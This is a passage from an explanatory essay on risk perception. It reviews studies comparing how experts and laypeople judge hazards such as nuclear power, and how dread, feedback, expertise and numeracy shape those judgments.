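In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) compared how three lay groups and 15 experts rated the risks of 30 activities and technologies. The laypeople were members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, college students, and members of the Active Club, a business and professional organisation. The experts all worked on risk assessment in some way, and included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer and a biochemist. Everyone gave a rating of 10 to the item they thought least risky and rated the others in proportion, so a rating of 200 meant 20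 times as risky. The table shows how each group ranked some of the items, with 1 as the most risky.

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
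| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Vaccinations | 30 | 29 | 29 | 25 |

The groups agreed about a lot, though people usually cite their gap on nuclear power. The League's and the experts' rankings of all 30 items correlate at 0.59, or 0.66 without nuclear power. The experts ranked X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier than the lay groups did, so they weren't simply calmer. The study couldn't have shown that experts see less risk overall, because each person rated everything relative to their own least risky item.

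For 25 of the hazards, the researchers found technical estimates of how many Americans die from them each year. The experts' average risk ratings correlated with these estimates at 0.92. The lay groups' correlations were 0.62 for the League, 0.50 for the students and 0.56 for the Active Club. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that when the experts rated risk, they were in effect estimating annual deaths.

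All four groups also rated the hazards on nine characteristics, and their average ratings were similar. Both experts and laypeople described the risks of nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable, catastrophic and dreaded. Across the 95 laypeople, risk ratings correlated at 0.68 with dread and at 0.71 with how likely an accident was to be fatal. In the League and student groups, those two ratings combined with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years closely predicted risk ratings (a multiple correlation of 0.95). The experts' risk ratings weren't related to any of the nine characteristics.

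The experts apparently recognised that nuclear power was dreadful and left this out of their judgment of its risk. This is good evidence for the received view if their dread ratings reflected their own feelings. But on the original questionnaire's dread scale, respondents rated whether *people* can think about a risk reasonably calmly or have great dread of it. An expert who felt perfectly calm about nuclear power could have given it the highest rating because the public's fear of it was well known. If so, we can learn little about the experts' own feelings from these ratings, and we can't conclude from the missing correlation that they set those feelings aside.

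### What laypeople meant by "risk"

The experts and the laypeople may also have been answering different questions. Laypeople's estimates of annual deaths are roughly in line with the technical ones, but their ratings of "risk" also reflect how bad things could get. To measure this, Slovic and his colleagues asked people how many times more deaths each hazard would cause in a disastrous year than in an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of the answers implied more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter implied at least 100,000.

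These beliefs explain much or all of the gap between the deaths that laypeople expected from nuclear power in an average year and the risk they saw in it. Someone who expects hardly any deaths in most years and 100,000 in a bad one has a reason to put nuclear power at the top of the list, whatever they feel about it. The belief may be badly wrong. The US government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and put the odds against such an accident in the following year at about 2,000,000 to 1. Dread may also have helped produce the belief. The questionnaire can't show whether it did, because it measured the feeling and the belief at the same time and changed neither.

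People may have reasons to worry about accidents that kill nobody. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths, but it badly damaged the nuclear industry. Slovic and his colleagues suggest that people took it as a sign that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it. In one of their studies, 78 students rated how much a small accident with each of 30 hazards would be a warning of worse to come. These ratings correlated at 0.58 with the dread factor and at 0.71 with the unknown factor. People learn little about the safety of buses when one skids on ice, but they may learn a lot about the safety of reactors from a partial meltdown, so it's reasonable for their risk estimates to rise only after the meltdown.

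Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed the Oregon data and found that risk ratings and dread ratings had different predictors. Most importantly, risk ratings, unlike dread ratings, correlated with expected deaths. So the laypeople weren't just reporting their dread when they rated risk. But their risk ratings did depend on how much they thought individuals benefit from each activity, which is some evidence for the affect heuristic, and arguably better evidence than the correlation with dread.

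### What averages hide

The correlation of 0.68 between dread and risk comes from averages over 95 people. It shows that the hazards people dread more on average also get higher average risk ratings. If dread shapes individual judgments, people who see more dread in a particular hazard than others do should also tend to rate it as riskier. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* tested this on the same 95 people, one hazard at a time.

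| Characteristic | Correlation with risk across hazards | Average correlation within a hazard | Within nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Likelihood that an accident is fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Familiarity | 0.05 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Voluntariness | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.20 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in dread account for about 6% of the variation in how risky people thought nuclear power was. The true relationship is probably stronger. Careless mistakes in individual ratings, which averaging removes, weaken the correlation, and so does a lack of variation in dread if nearly everyone agrees that nuclear power is dreadful. Even with a generous allowance for these problems, it's hard to argue from these data that dread dominates a typical layperson's judgment. But if the dread scale measured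 people's beliefs about how others feel, it may have missed much of the effect of their own feelings.

Averaging flatters the experts too. Suppose that part of each expert's rating follows the death statistics perfectly and the rest is random error, with k times as much variance as the accurate part. The average of n experts' ratings then correlates with the statistics at

r = 1 / √(1 + k/n)

With 15 experts, a correlation of 0.92 gives a k of about 2.7. Setting n to 1 then gives a correlation of 0.52 for a single expert. This is the extreme case, in which the experts shared none of their errors. If they shared some, averaging would not have removed those errors, and a typical expert's correlation would be nearer to 0.92. But the 0.92 is compatible with individual experts whose judgments matched the death statistics poorly, perhaps because of feelings that differed from one expert to the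 next.

### Rowe and Wright's review

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine comparisons of experts and laypeople, including the Oregon study and some of the toxicologist surveys. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. In their view, the early studies had weak methods, and the later ones did not separate the effects of expertise from those of other traits.

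Experts tend to be male and highly educated, and both traits are associated with lower risk ratings. Gutteling and Kuttschreuter surveyed experts and laypeople about the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004) point out in *Aviation Risk Perception* that 93% of the experts in that survey were men, compared with 63% of the laypeople, and that 88% were highly educated, compared with 41%. Suppose that men give the bug an average risk rating of 4, women give it 6, and expertise makes no difference. The experts would then average 4.14 and the laypeople 4.74, so a researcher who ignored gender would report that experts see less risk.

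Several of the nine studies gave few or no details of who took part, so it is impossible to correct their results for demographic differences between experts and the public. Matching the two groups doesn't always solve the problem either. If computer experts are mostly young, educated men, a sample of them chosen to match the general population will not be representative of computer experts in general.

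Self-selection causes a similar problem. Sjöberg (1992), in *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication*, describes a survey of Swedish students in their last year of school. Those on science and technology programmes were much less worried about nuclear technology than other students, and this gap was larger than the one between men and women. Some of these students would later become experts, but they didn't yet have expert knowledge. A low estimate from a nuclear engineer may therefore partly reflect the attitudes that led them to study engineering.

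Rowe and Wright showed that the evidence for a difference between experts and laypeople was poor, but not that the two groups judge risks alike. Their argument is also mainly about the cause of the difference. If a panel of experts gives low ratings because most of them are men, the ratings are still low, but expertise doesn't explain them.

### Underwriters, pilots and mechanics

Most early comparisons didn't check whether anyone's judgments were correct. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) tried to in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*. They compared university students with insurance underwriters, chosen as the experts because their job includes judging the chances of death. They also asked for frequencies rather than "risk", so the two groups could not differ just because they understood that word differently.

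The participants judged how likely people are to die from various conditions, and how likely a person is to die from a condition once they have it. These can be very different, since hardly anyone in Britain dies of rabies but almost everyone who develops it does. The underwriters did better than the students on several measures, but the differences were small. Both groups were quite good at ranking the conditions. Both also overestimated the two kinds of probability and underestimated how much deadlier one condition is than another. Someone making the second error might judge that one condition kills 50 times as many people as another when it actually kills 1,000 times as many.

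Wright and colleagues didn't measure feelings, so the shared errors could have several causes. An unpleasant list of ways to die might have raised all the estimates, as sad newspaper stories did for Tversky and Johnson's readers. People may also be bad at working with very small numbers. If feeling was responsible, it affected the underwriters' estimates as well as the students'. Either way, the study shows that professional experience with a type of risk doesn't necessarily remove a large and consistent error about it.

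Thomson and colleagues found a clearer advantage for experts in a study with unusually well-matched groups. They compared 36 Turkish helicopter pilots, who had flown for an average of 2,412 hours, with 28 trainees, who averaged 55 hours. All were men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school, although the pilots were about ten years older. Both groups rated the riskiness of 13 types of incident, such as power loss and birdstrikes, from 0 to 100.

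The pilots rated five of the incidents significantly lower than the trainees did and the rest about the same. For birdstrikes, the average rating was 30.3 among pilots and 46.3 among trainees. The pilots' ratings also matched the actual frequencies of the incidents better, with an average correlation of 0.29 compared with −0.04 for the trainees. The difference is significant, but the pilots still weren't very accurate. The frequencies are also a rough standard, since they seem to come from only 81 incidents, none of which involved a birdstrike, a lightning strike or an electrical failure.

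The correlation may be low partly because the pilots did not judge risk by frequency alone. Among equally common incidents, they saw more risk in those more likely to injure or kill someone (an average partial correlation of 0.43). In this respect they resembled the public in the Oregon study more than they resembled the experts. The trainees may have overrated rare incidents because their instructors spent about as much time on rare accidents as on common ones, rather than because of dread. Dread wasn't among the 15 characteristics on which the pilots and trainees rated the incidents, so the study doesn't show whether the pilots' better judgments were also less affect-laden.

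Experts can also make large errors that probably have little to do with feeling. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment in which people saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated the share of failures due to each. Some people saw a version with several major causes missing. To account for the missing causes in one version, they should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" from about 8% to 47%. College students only doubled it, and professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

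In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. In 1978, official reviewers were certain that the *Reactor Safety Study* had also understated the uncertainty in its estimates, though they couldn't say by how much.

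*Facts vs. Fears* does not conclude that either side is right about nuclear power. Vivid images of disaster could make the public's estimates too high, but experts' estimates may be too low because some failures are hard to imagine. An engineer who overlooks a way for a reactor to fail will underestimate the probability of disaster, however calm and careful they are.

### Sjöberg's critique

Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, thought the received view was wrong about both the public and experts. In a 1992 report, he complained that the original psychometric studies used small, unrepresentative samples, that later telephone surveys on nuclear waste had response rates of only about 35%, and that researchers had analysed averages when they wanted to explain what individuals think. He cited Gardner and Gould, who analysed individual answers from the general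 public in a 1989 study and found that the risk characteristics explained considerably less than they had in the earlier work.

Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, adds that novelty matters little for perceived risk, that researchers had measured dread badly, and that dread's effect is weak. The Oregon group's own data support him on novelty, since familiarity was practically unrelated to risk ratings. Whether their data support him on dread depends largely on which correlation one relies on, since dread's correlation with perceived risk was 0.68 across hazards but averaged only 0.19 within a hazard.

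One of Sjöberg's studies suggests that terrible consequences may affect what people want done about a risk without affecting their estimate of it. He asked 157 people to rate 43 risks. The average rating of a risk's size correlated at 0.97 with its judged probability and at −0.07 with the severity of its consequences. Demand to reduce the risk correlated at 0.09 with probability and at 0.81 with severity. These people apparently used "risk" to mean probability, unlike the Americans in *Rating the Risks*, and wanted protection from bad outcomes even when they thought them unlikely. Sjöberg used averages here too, despite his objections to them, so the figures probably exaggerate how consistent individuals were.

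If that pattern is typical, strong public opposition to nuclear power is poor evidence that people's feelings have inflated their estimate of the chance of an accident. They could accept the engineers' estimate and still demand more safety.

Sjöberg claims that experts' risk judgments have the same structure as the public's, meaning that the same attitudes and beliefs predict high or low ratings in both groups. He also claims that experts see about as much risk as the public does, except in hazards they are responsible for managing, which they rate as far less risky.

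A study of radiation experts, summarised by the European research project CARISMAND (2018), illustrates the exception. Specialists in nuclear waste and ionising radiation rated all hazards from nuclear technology low, but they rated radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, as high as the public did. Knowledge of radiation can't explain this difference by itself, because the experts had that knowledge in both cases. Radon may simply be more dangerous than well-managed nuclear waste. The experts may also have trusted their own profession's safety measures, or felt favourably towards the industry that employed them.

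In a 1992 report, Sjöberg divided experts into promoters and protectors. Promoters worry about the downsides of excessive caution and tend to complain that the public panics over nothing, while protectors warn people about dangers and tend to complain that nobody listens. Earthquake specialists, for example, lament that public interest in safety fades within a year or so of a damaging quake. On this account, the received view looked convincing partly because researchers kept comparing the public with promoters. If promoters like the technology they work on, their risk estimates could depend on feeling as much as anyone's, but the feeling would lower the estimates.

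The evidence that experts' and the public's risk judgments share the same structure is thinner. Sjöberg (2004), in *Gene Technology in the eyes of the public and experts*, surveyed 469 members of the Swedish public and 49 experts about genetically modified food. The public rated it the worst of 18 technologies. The experts were much more positive throughout, but Sjöberg found that their attitudes and risk perceptions behaved similarly to the public's, and that the same models could explain the difference between the groups. With only 49 experts, however, he could easily have missed a moderate difference in structure. A shared structure also wouldn't prove that the two groups share the same feelings, because if both see more risk in modified food when they think it harms wildlife, they may both be reasoning from evidence.

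Sjöberg didn't think that feeling explained much of the public's reaction either. In his 1992 report, he rejected the idea that people respond to risk in a highly emotional or phobic way, and in *Risk Perception* (1998) he treated attitudes and moral values as crucial. If he is right, experts and laypeople are more alike than is usually thought, partly because dread matters less to both groups' judgments.

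### Nuclear waste, biotechnology and nanotechnology

Most studies of particular technologies find that experts give lower risk ratings than the public. On nuclear waste, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993) concluded in *Decidedly Different* that experts and the public had radically different views of a planned underground repository. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, surveyed about 1,000 scientists and engineers and found big differences among the experts. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and university scientists saw more than those who consulted for business or worked for federal organisations. Toxicologists' views of chemicals varied with their employers in much the same way.

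Both studies found that one group gave lower risk estimates than another, but neither shows that feeling had less influence on the lower estimates. Rowe and Wright criticised both studies for giving too few details about their participants. Barke and Jenkins-Smith's results also raise the question of which experts to trust, because a physicist knows more about how waste behaves in a container, while a biologist may know more about what happens if it gets out.

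Savadori and colleagues (2004) found in *Expert and Public Perception of Risk from Biotechnology* that the public saw more risk than experts did in every biotechnology application studied. For food applications, laypeople's risk ratings depended on how harmful and beneficial they thought an application was, how familiar it was, and how well science understood it. Experts' ratings depended only on perceived harm and benefit. If anything, the role of benefit suggests that experts used the affect heuristic too, although it could also mean that they had good reasons to think the most useful applications were the safest.

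*Expert and public perceptions of gene-edited crops*, a Japanese survey of 3,197 people, was better designed to isolate expertise because it divided participants into molecular biologists, experts in other fields and the lay public. A difference between the first two groups can't be due to scientific training in general. The groups differed in how they saw the risks, benefits and value of the technologies. But a biologist who sees less risk and more benefit in gene editing may know more about it or like it more, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

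Experts sometimes rate a risk higher than other groups do. *The Differences in Risk Perception between Practitioners in the Non-Coal-Mining Industry* (2022) reviews earlier comparisons and notes that experts saw more risk of a radiation leak than nuclear power plant employees did. In construction, architects saw the least risk and engineers the most, with contractors and safety professionals in between. All of these groups know a good deal about their industry, so they are hard to place on a single scale from emotional layperson to detached expert.

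*Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards* (Siegrist and colleagues, 2007) comes closest to a direct test of whether dread matters only to the public. The researchers asked 375 laypeople and 46 experts to judge 20 applications of nanotechnology. Laypeople saw greater risks than experts did, but in both groups, how dreadful an application seemed and trust in government agencies were important predictors of how risky it seemed. Experts may have dreaded some applications because they had good evidence of danger, but the same could be true of the public.

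## When does experience in a field weaken the influence of feeling?

Dread predicted how risky nanotechnology seemed to both experts and the public, so knowing a lot about a field is probably not enough to keep feeling from influencing a judgment. Repeatedly finding out whether one's judgments were right may help more. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain knows by the next evening whether it rained. A psychiatrist who keeps a patient in hospital for fear that he will attack someone never learns whether he would have.

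If a forecaster's dislike of rain raised her estimates of its likelihood, she would soon see that it rained less often than she predicted, but a psychiatrist's fear of violent patients could raise his estimates of their risk for a whole career without his noticing.

### Which experts find out whether they were right?

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, explain why only some experts give good probabilities. They look mainly at calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time.

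Their explanation, which Bolger and Wright first proposed in 1994, relies heavily on what they call learnability. A task is learnable if experts have plenty of relevant data, a good model of what causes the events and, perhaps most importantly, feedback on their earlier judgments. Experts can also do badly because they know too little about the subject or about probability, or because they have to answer in an unfamiliar form, such as giving odds when they never bet. The table compares some of the fields in their review.

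| Field | What experts find out | Quality of their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Whether it rained, within a day or so | Very good |
| Horse racing | Which horse won, within minutes | Very good |
| Bridge | How the hand turned out, within minutes | Very good |
| Blackjack dealing | Thousands of results a week, which dealers have little reason to track | No better than laypeople's |
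| Clinical psychology | Often little, and late | Poor in at least one well-known study |

Forecasters at the US National Weather Service have predicted some types of weather more accurately than the available statistical methods. They see the output of those methods before making their own forecasts, and they practice putting numbers on their uncertainty every day. Exposure to results isn't enough to make people's estimates accurate. Blackjack dealers were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands come up, probably because they had no reason to pay attention.

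Feedback can also mislead. Wright and colleagues borrow the example of a busy waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them worse service. They then tip badly, and he concludes that he is a good judge. Psychiatrists have a similar problem, because they see how patients behave after release but not how the patients they kept in would have behaved if released.

A 1966 US court ruling led to the release or transfer of 967 offenders from maximum-security psychiatric hospitals, and people expected terrible consequences. Murray and Thomson report in *The Influence of Internal Versus External Attributions of Crime Causality* that only 20% had a new conviction after four years, mostly for non-violent crimes. Some of the 967 had moved to ordinary hospitals, where they had fewer opportunities to offend, but the result still suggests that many were less dangerous than people thought.

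Learnability is a theory of when judgments become accurate, and accurate judgments can still depend on feeling. In the model from the first section, a judge's estimate depends on how they feel about a hazard (a) and how heavily they rely on that feeling (b). Feedback might reduce b, but it might instead change a until the feeling matches the evidence. For example, an old sailor who relies on his unease would make accurate but affect-laden forecasts if he felt uneasy under exactly those skies that tend to bring storms.

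Forecasts are best calibrated in fields such as weather and bridge. Few people dread rain or a bad hand, so this calibration doesn't show that feedback can overcome a strong feeling.

### Forensic clinicians

Clinicians who predict whether a patient will hurt someone get poor feedback, and the subject is hard to think about calmly. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. These forensic psychologists and psychiatrists read summaries of real cases and judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital.

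In the best-known result, clinicians whose job is to assess the risk of violence decided whether to discharge a patient called Mr Jones. Of those who read that 20 of every 100 patients like him would commit an act of violence, 41% refused. When the same risk was described to others as a 20% chance, only 21% refused.

Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to the images each wording evoked. In follow-up research, they found that "20%" led people to picture one patient who would probably not harm anyone, while "20 of every 100" led them to picture the violent patients, for example a man losing control and killing someone. On this account, the frequency wording made clinicians more cautious because it frightened them more.

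However, both groups were given the same estimate, so the experiment shows that images can affect a decision but doesn't show that they affect estimates of probability. When clinicians made their own estimates, those who answered in frequencies gave lower likelihoods on average than those who answered in probabilities, although frightening images should have raised them. But for any given likelihood, clinicians who stated it as a frequency saw the patient as a higher risk than those who stated it as a probability. Perhaps picturing violence makes a risk feel more serious without making it seem more likely.

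Clinicians also gave lower estimates when the answer scale offered more options for small probabilities, and instruction in making such judgments didn't eliminate this effect. They apparently had no firm number in mind, as one would expect of people who rarely learn how their predictions turned out.

If images explain the Mr Jones result, a vivid description of violence should also make clinicians more cautious. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up survey of 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work, tested this. Frequency wording and vivid descriptions both led to more cautious decisions, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. These psychologists have presumably met more violent patients, so they may have had more vivid memories. In that case, experience strengthened the influence of feeling. But they may also have been more used to being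 blamed when a patient they release attacks someone, which would be a reason for caution even without vivid images.

Murray and Thomson compared 12 clinicians who had at least five years' experience with 21 trainees and assistants and 22 laypeople. Everyone read nine accounts of violent crimes that attributed each crime to either the offender's character or his circumstances. The clinicians and the laypeople rated offenders as more dangerous when the account blamed character, by about the same amount. The trainees' ratings changed much less, perhaps because their training was recent.

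This is weak evidence about affect. A violent character is a better reason than a run of bad luck to expect more violence, so some of the change was probably reasonable. The study was also small, and the analysis treated several hundred ratings from 55 people as if each came from a different person, which makes the differences look more reliable than they are.

None of this settles how accurate clinicians are. Hilton, Harris and colleagues (2005), in *Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decision Makers*, cite evidence that actuarial assessments, which calculate risk statistically, predict violent reoffending best. Murray and Thomson are less convinced, citing a review of seven studies that tried both methods on the same people. Two favoured clinicians, two favoured statistics but used formulas that hadn't been tested on new cases, and three were inconclusive.

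### Familiar and unfamiliar stocks

In financial markets, risk and expected return usually rise together, because few people would hold a risky asset unless they expected it to earn more than a safe one. An analyst who thinks the safest stocks will also earn the most may be judging both risk and return by how much they like the companies.

Yoav Ganzach tested this in experiments published in 2000, which Slovic and colleagues summarise in *The affect heuristic*. People judged both the risk and the return of unfamiliar stocks by their overall attitude to the stock, so they expected stocks they saw as good to have high returns and low risk. For familiar stocks, judged risk and return rose together, as they do in real markets.

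Ganzach, Ellis and colleagues (2008), in *On the perception and operationalization of risk perception*, describe the participants as financial analysts with extensive financial education. This makes the result harder to dismiss than if they had been undergraduates, as participants in much of this research are. Their training alone didn't prevent the inverse relation, and they seem to have avoided it only for stocks they knew.

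Ganzach also found, in one experiment, that the correlation between risk and return was positive when people judged risk first and negative when they judged return first. A fixed attitude to each asset would make the correlation negative in either order, so attitude is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Like the toxicologists' feelings about chemicals, a global attitude could itself come from evidence.

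People without any training can judge risk quite well if they have the relevant numbers. Ganzach and colleagues gave first-year business students 12 imaginary investments with stated outcomes and probabilities. The students' risk ratings had an average correlation of 0.53 with the standard deviation of the outcomes, a common measure of financial risk, and −0.28 with the expected value. They tended slightly to rate investments with higher expected value as less risky, but they responded mostly to the standard deviation. Bontempo, Bottom and Weber (1997), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, likewise found that Taiwanese security analysts and students rated the riskiness of lotteries similarly. Professional experience may add little when the probabilities are stated.

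Kempf, Merkle and Niessen-Ruenzi (2012), in *Low Risk and High Return*, measured feelings directly by asking German students to rate the 30 large companies in the DAX index on four scales, such as good–bad and strong–weak. The students also predicted each stock's risk and return over the next year. The researchers paid them more for accurate answers and offered them the companies' financial figures, which the students looked at in 96% of cases.

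The students still expected higher returns and lower risk from companies they felt better about. So did a control group who rated their feelings only after making all their predictions, so being asked about feelings hadn't simply prompted those predictions. The link was weaker among students who scored well on a financial literacy test and stronger among those who felt confident about judging the company. However, a student who calls a company "strong" may be describing its business rather than a feeling, so the scales probably measured some beliefs as well.

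These companies were household names, but familiarity didn't help the students as it had in Ganzach's experiments, probably because they weren't familiar with the stocks themselves. Someone can know a carmaker from its cars and advertisements without knowing how much its share price moves, whereas an analyst who has followed a stock for years has seen its price rise and fall many times. If that difference explains the result, experience helps when it includes the outcomes that the expert has to predict. But stock prices move for many reasons, so even analysts get ambiguous feedback, and Murray and Thomson cite stock forecasting as a field in which experts often do badly.

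In *The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits*, Sokolowska and Sleboda (2015) compared experts and laypeople on hazards that ranged from investments to stem cell research. Technical expertise helped people avoid the inverse relation for hazards that science understands well, but not for new and poorly understood ones. They also found that feeling guided people's judgments of a hazard's overall risks and benefits, but not of specific ones. An expert's answer to "how dangerous is this technology?" may therefore be more affect-laden than their answer to a question about one of its specific risks.

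Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, call the evidence on expertise inconclusive. In their survey of 3,228 Swedes, they expected people who enjoy effortful thinking to be less prone to the inverse relation. Instead, those people judged risk and benefit to be inversely related, while the people who least enjoyed such thinking judged them to be positively related. This counts against the view that the inverse relation is a sign that people aren't thinking. People who think a lot about pesticides may become more firmly for or against them, and then judge the risks and benefits to fit that attitude.

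### Intelligence agents

Valerie Reyna and colleagues at Cornell University gave intelligence agents, college students and other adults 30 choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2014), they report that the wording of the choices influenced the agents more than it did the students, and that the agents were more confident in their decisions. The other adults generally fell between the two groups.

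One of these problems concerns a threat to 600 lives. In one wording, people choose between saving 200 for certain and a gamble with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. In the other, they choose between 400 certain deaths and a gamble with a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 die. Both wordings describe the same options, and the gamble saves 200 people on average (1/3 × 600). But people tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, which psychologists call a framing effect. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that agents were more willing than students to gamble with lives when the problem described losses.

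The agents' stronger framing effect is only indirect evidence that they are more emotional. The problems state the probabilities, so nobody had to estimate one, and a framing effect doesn't require a feeling. Reyna explains it with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people decide mainly by the gist of their options. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (2026) describes how this works. The gist of the first wording is a choice between saving some people for certain and perhaps saving none, which favours certainty. The gist of the second is a choice between some people certainly dying and perhaps none dying, which favours the gamble. A change to the task based on this theory made the students in Reyna's experiment look as biased as the agents.

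Framing effects also have possible explanations that don't involve feeling. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023) points out that "200 people are saved" doesn't mention the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble covers everyone. Completing the description can change the effect considerably. But framing effects can survive complete descriptions, as the title of the 2026 paper indicates, so missing information can't explain all of them.

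Feeling could still be involved, since most people have feelings about deaths and use them to decide which gist matters. Reyna (2018) argues in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* that people rely more on gist, their overall impression of a problem, as they gain experience in a field. She argues that some biases therefore grow with expertise, even though relying on gist often leads to better decisions. These experiments don't establish whether that overall impression is affective.

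### Events that have never happened

Feedback reveals errors quickly when events are common. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 200 days, and the true chance is 50%. She expects about 140 wet days and sees about 100, so her mistake is obvious within a year.

Now suppose that two engineers disagree about a disaster that has never happened. One puts its probability at 1% a year and the other at 0.1%. The chance of getting through 30 years without the disaster is

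0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74 if the first engineer is right

0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.97 if the second engineer is right

Someone who initially thought the two engineers equally likely to be right should now give the second a 57% chance of being right (0.97 / (0.97 + 0.74)). Most of a career's experience has done little to settle a tenfold disagreement. If dread had inflated the first engineer's estimate, or affection for the technology had lowered the second's, neither engineer would have learned much about that bias from experience.

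Human extinction is an even harder case, because nobody could see a forecast of it come true. Anyone who checks such a forecast will find that extinction hasn't happened, whether the estimate was sensible or absurd.

Experts can sometimes learn about rare events in other ways. Murray and Thomson mention the argument that detailed investigations of a rare event can teach a whole profession about its causes. A pilot, for example, can learn from a crash on another continent. But this only works after an accident has happened. For an unprecedented event, experts can study only near misses and smaller failures, and they have to judge how closely these resemble it.

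Experts may also understand the causes well enough to do without a track record. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will collapse under a certain load even if nobody has ever built one like it. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, therefore don't reject expert forecasts of unprecedented events altogether. They think experts may deserve special trust where the causes are local and well understood, and that all kinds of expertise are weakest where there is little relevant history and the causes are poorly understood. They write about industrial accidents, but the same reasoning applies to other catastrophes.

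When data are missing, people often split an event into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but Wright and colleagues warn that it magnifies any consistent error in the steps. In a hypothetical example, a catastrophe requires four steps, and the evidence supports a 50% chance of each, given the ones before it. The probability of the catastrophe is then about 6% (0.5⁴). If a feeling about the whole subject raises each estimate to 60%, the individual estimates still look reasonable, but the result roughly doubles to 13% (0.6⁴).

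Wright and colleagues say that when nobody can check a set of probabilities against outcomes, an analyst can at most make sure they are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. This is a weak safeguard, because estimates shaped by fear or enthusiasm can still be coherent. In two of their earlier studies, people whose probabilities were more coherent weren't better calibrated.

Without feedback, experts' errors can go uncorrected whether or not feeling caused them. An expert may have used a bad analogy, copied a figure from a colleague or made a mistake in arithmetic. The underwriters who overestimated the chances of death, for example, may have been bad with small numbers. Researchers could test whether feeling plays a part by measuring both how specialists feel about a hazard and how probable they think it is, but such studies seem to be scarce for physicians, climate scientists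 and nuclear engineers.

Physicians provide a good example of how a reasoning error can produce an alarming estimate without any feeling of alarm. Wright and colleagues cite a 1982 review by David Eddy, who found that doctors misunderstood how the chance of a positive X-ray in a woman with breast cancer relates to the chance of cancer in a woman with a positive X-ray. Suppose that 1% of the women tested have cancer, and that the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. A woman with a positive result then has about a 7.5% chance of having cancer, but a doctor who confuses the two probabilities will put it at 80%.

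## Does skill with numbers keep feeling out of probability judgments?

Better arithmetic would correct a doctor who mistakes a 7.5% chance of cancer for an 80% chance, but it would less obviously help someone whose estimate is too high because they are frightened. Many experts are much better with numbers than the public is. If that skill keeps feeling out of probability judgments, feeling should affect engineers' and actuaries' estimates less than laypeople's, even for events too rare to provide feedback.

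Psychologists call skill with numbers "numeracy" and measure it with short tests. One easy question is how many times a fair die would come up even in 1,000 rolls. In a nationally representative American sample, 57% gave the correct answer, 500, compared with 85% of a group of accountants in *The loss-bet paradox* (Peters, Fennema and Tiede, 2018).

The Berlin Numeracy Test is harder. One of its questions describes a town of 1,000 people, 500 of whom sing in a choir. Of the singers, 100 are men, and of the other 500 people, 300 are men. The task is to find the chance that a randomly chosen man sings in the choir. The town has 400 men and 100 of them sing, so the answer is 25%. People who divide the 100 male singers by all 500 singers get 20%.

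People who do well on numeracy tests also tend to do well on intelligence tests and to have more education. Researchers can't assign people to be good with numbers, so they mostly compare people who already differ, and some of what they attribute to numeracy may be due to intelligence or education.

### Jelly beans and exam marks

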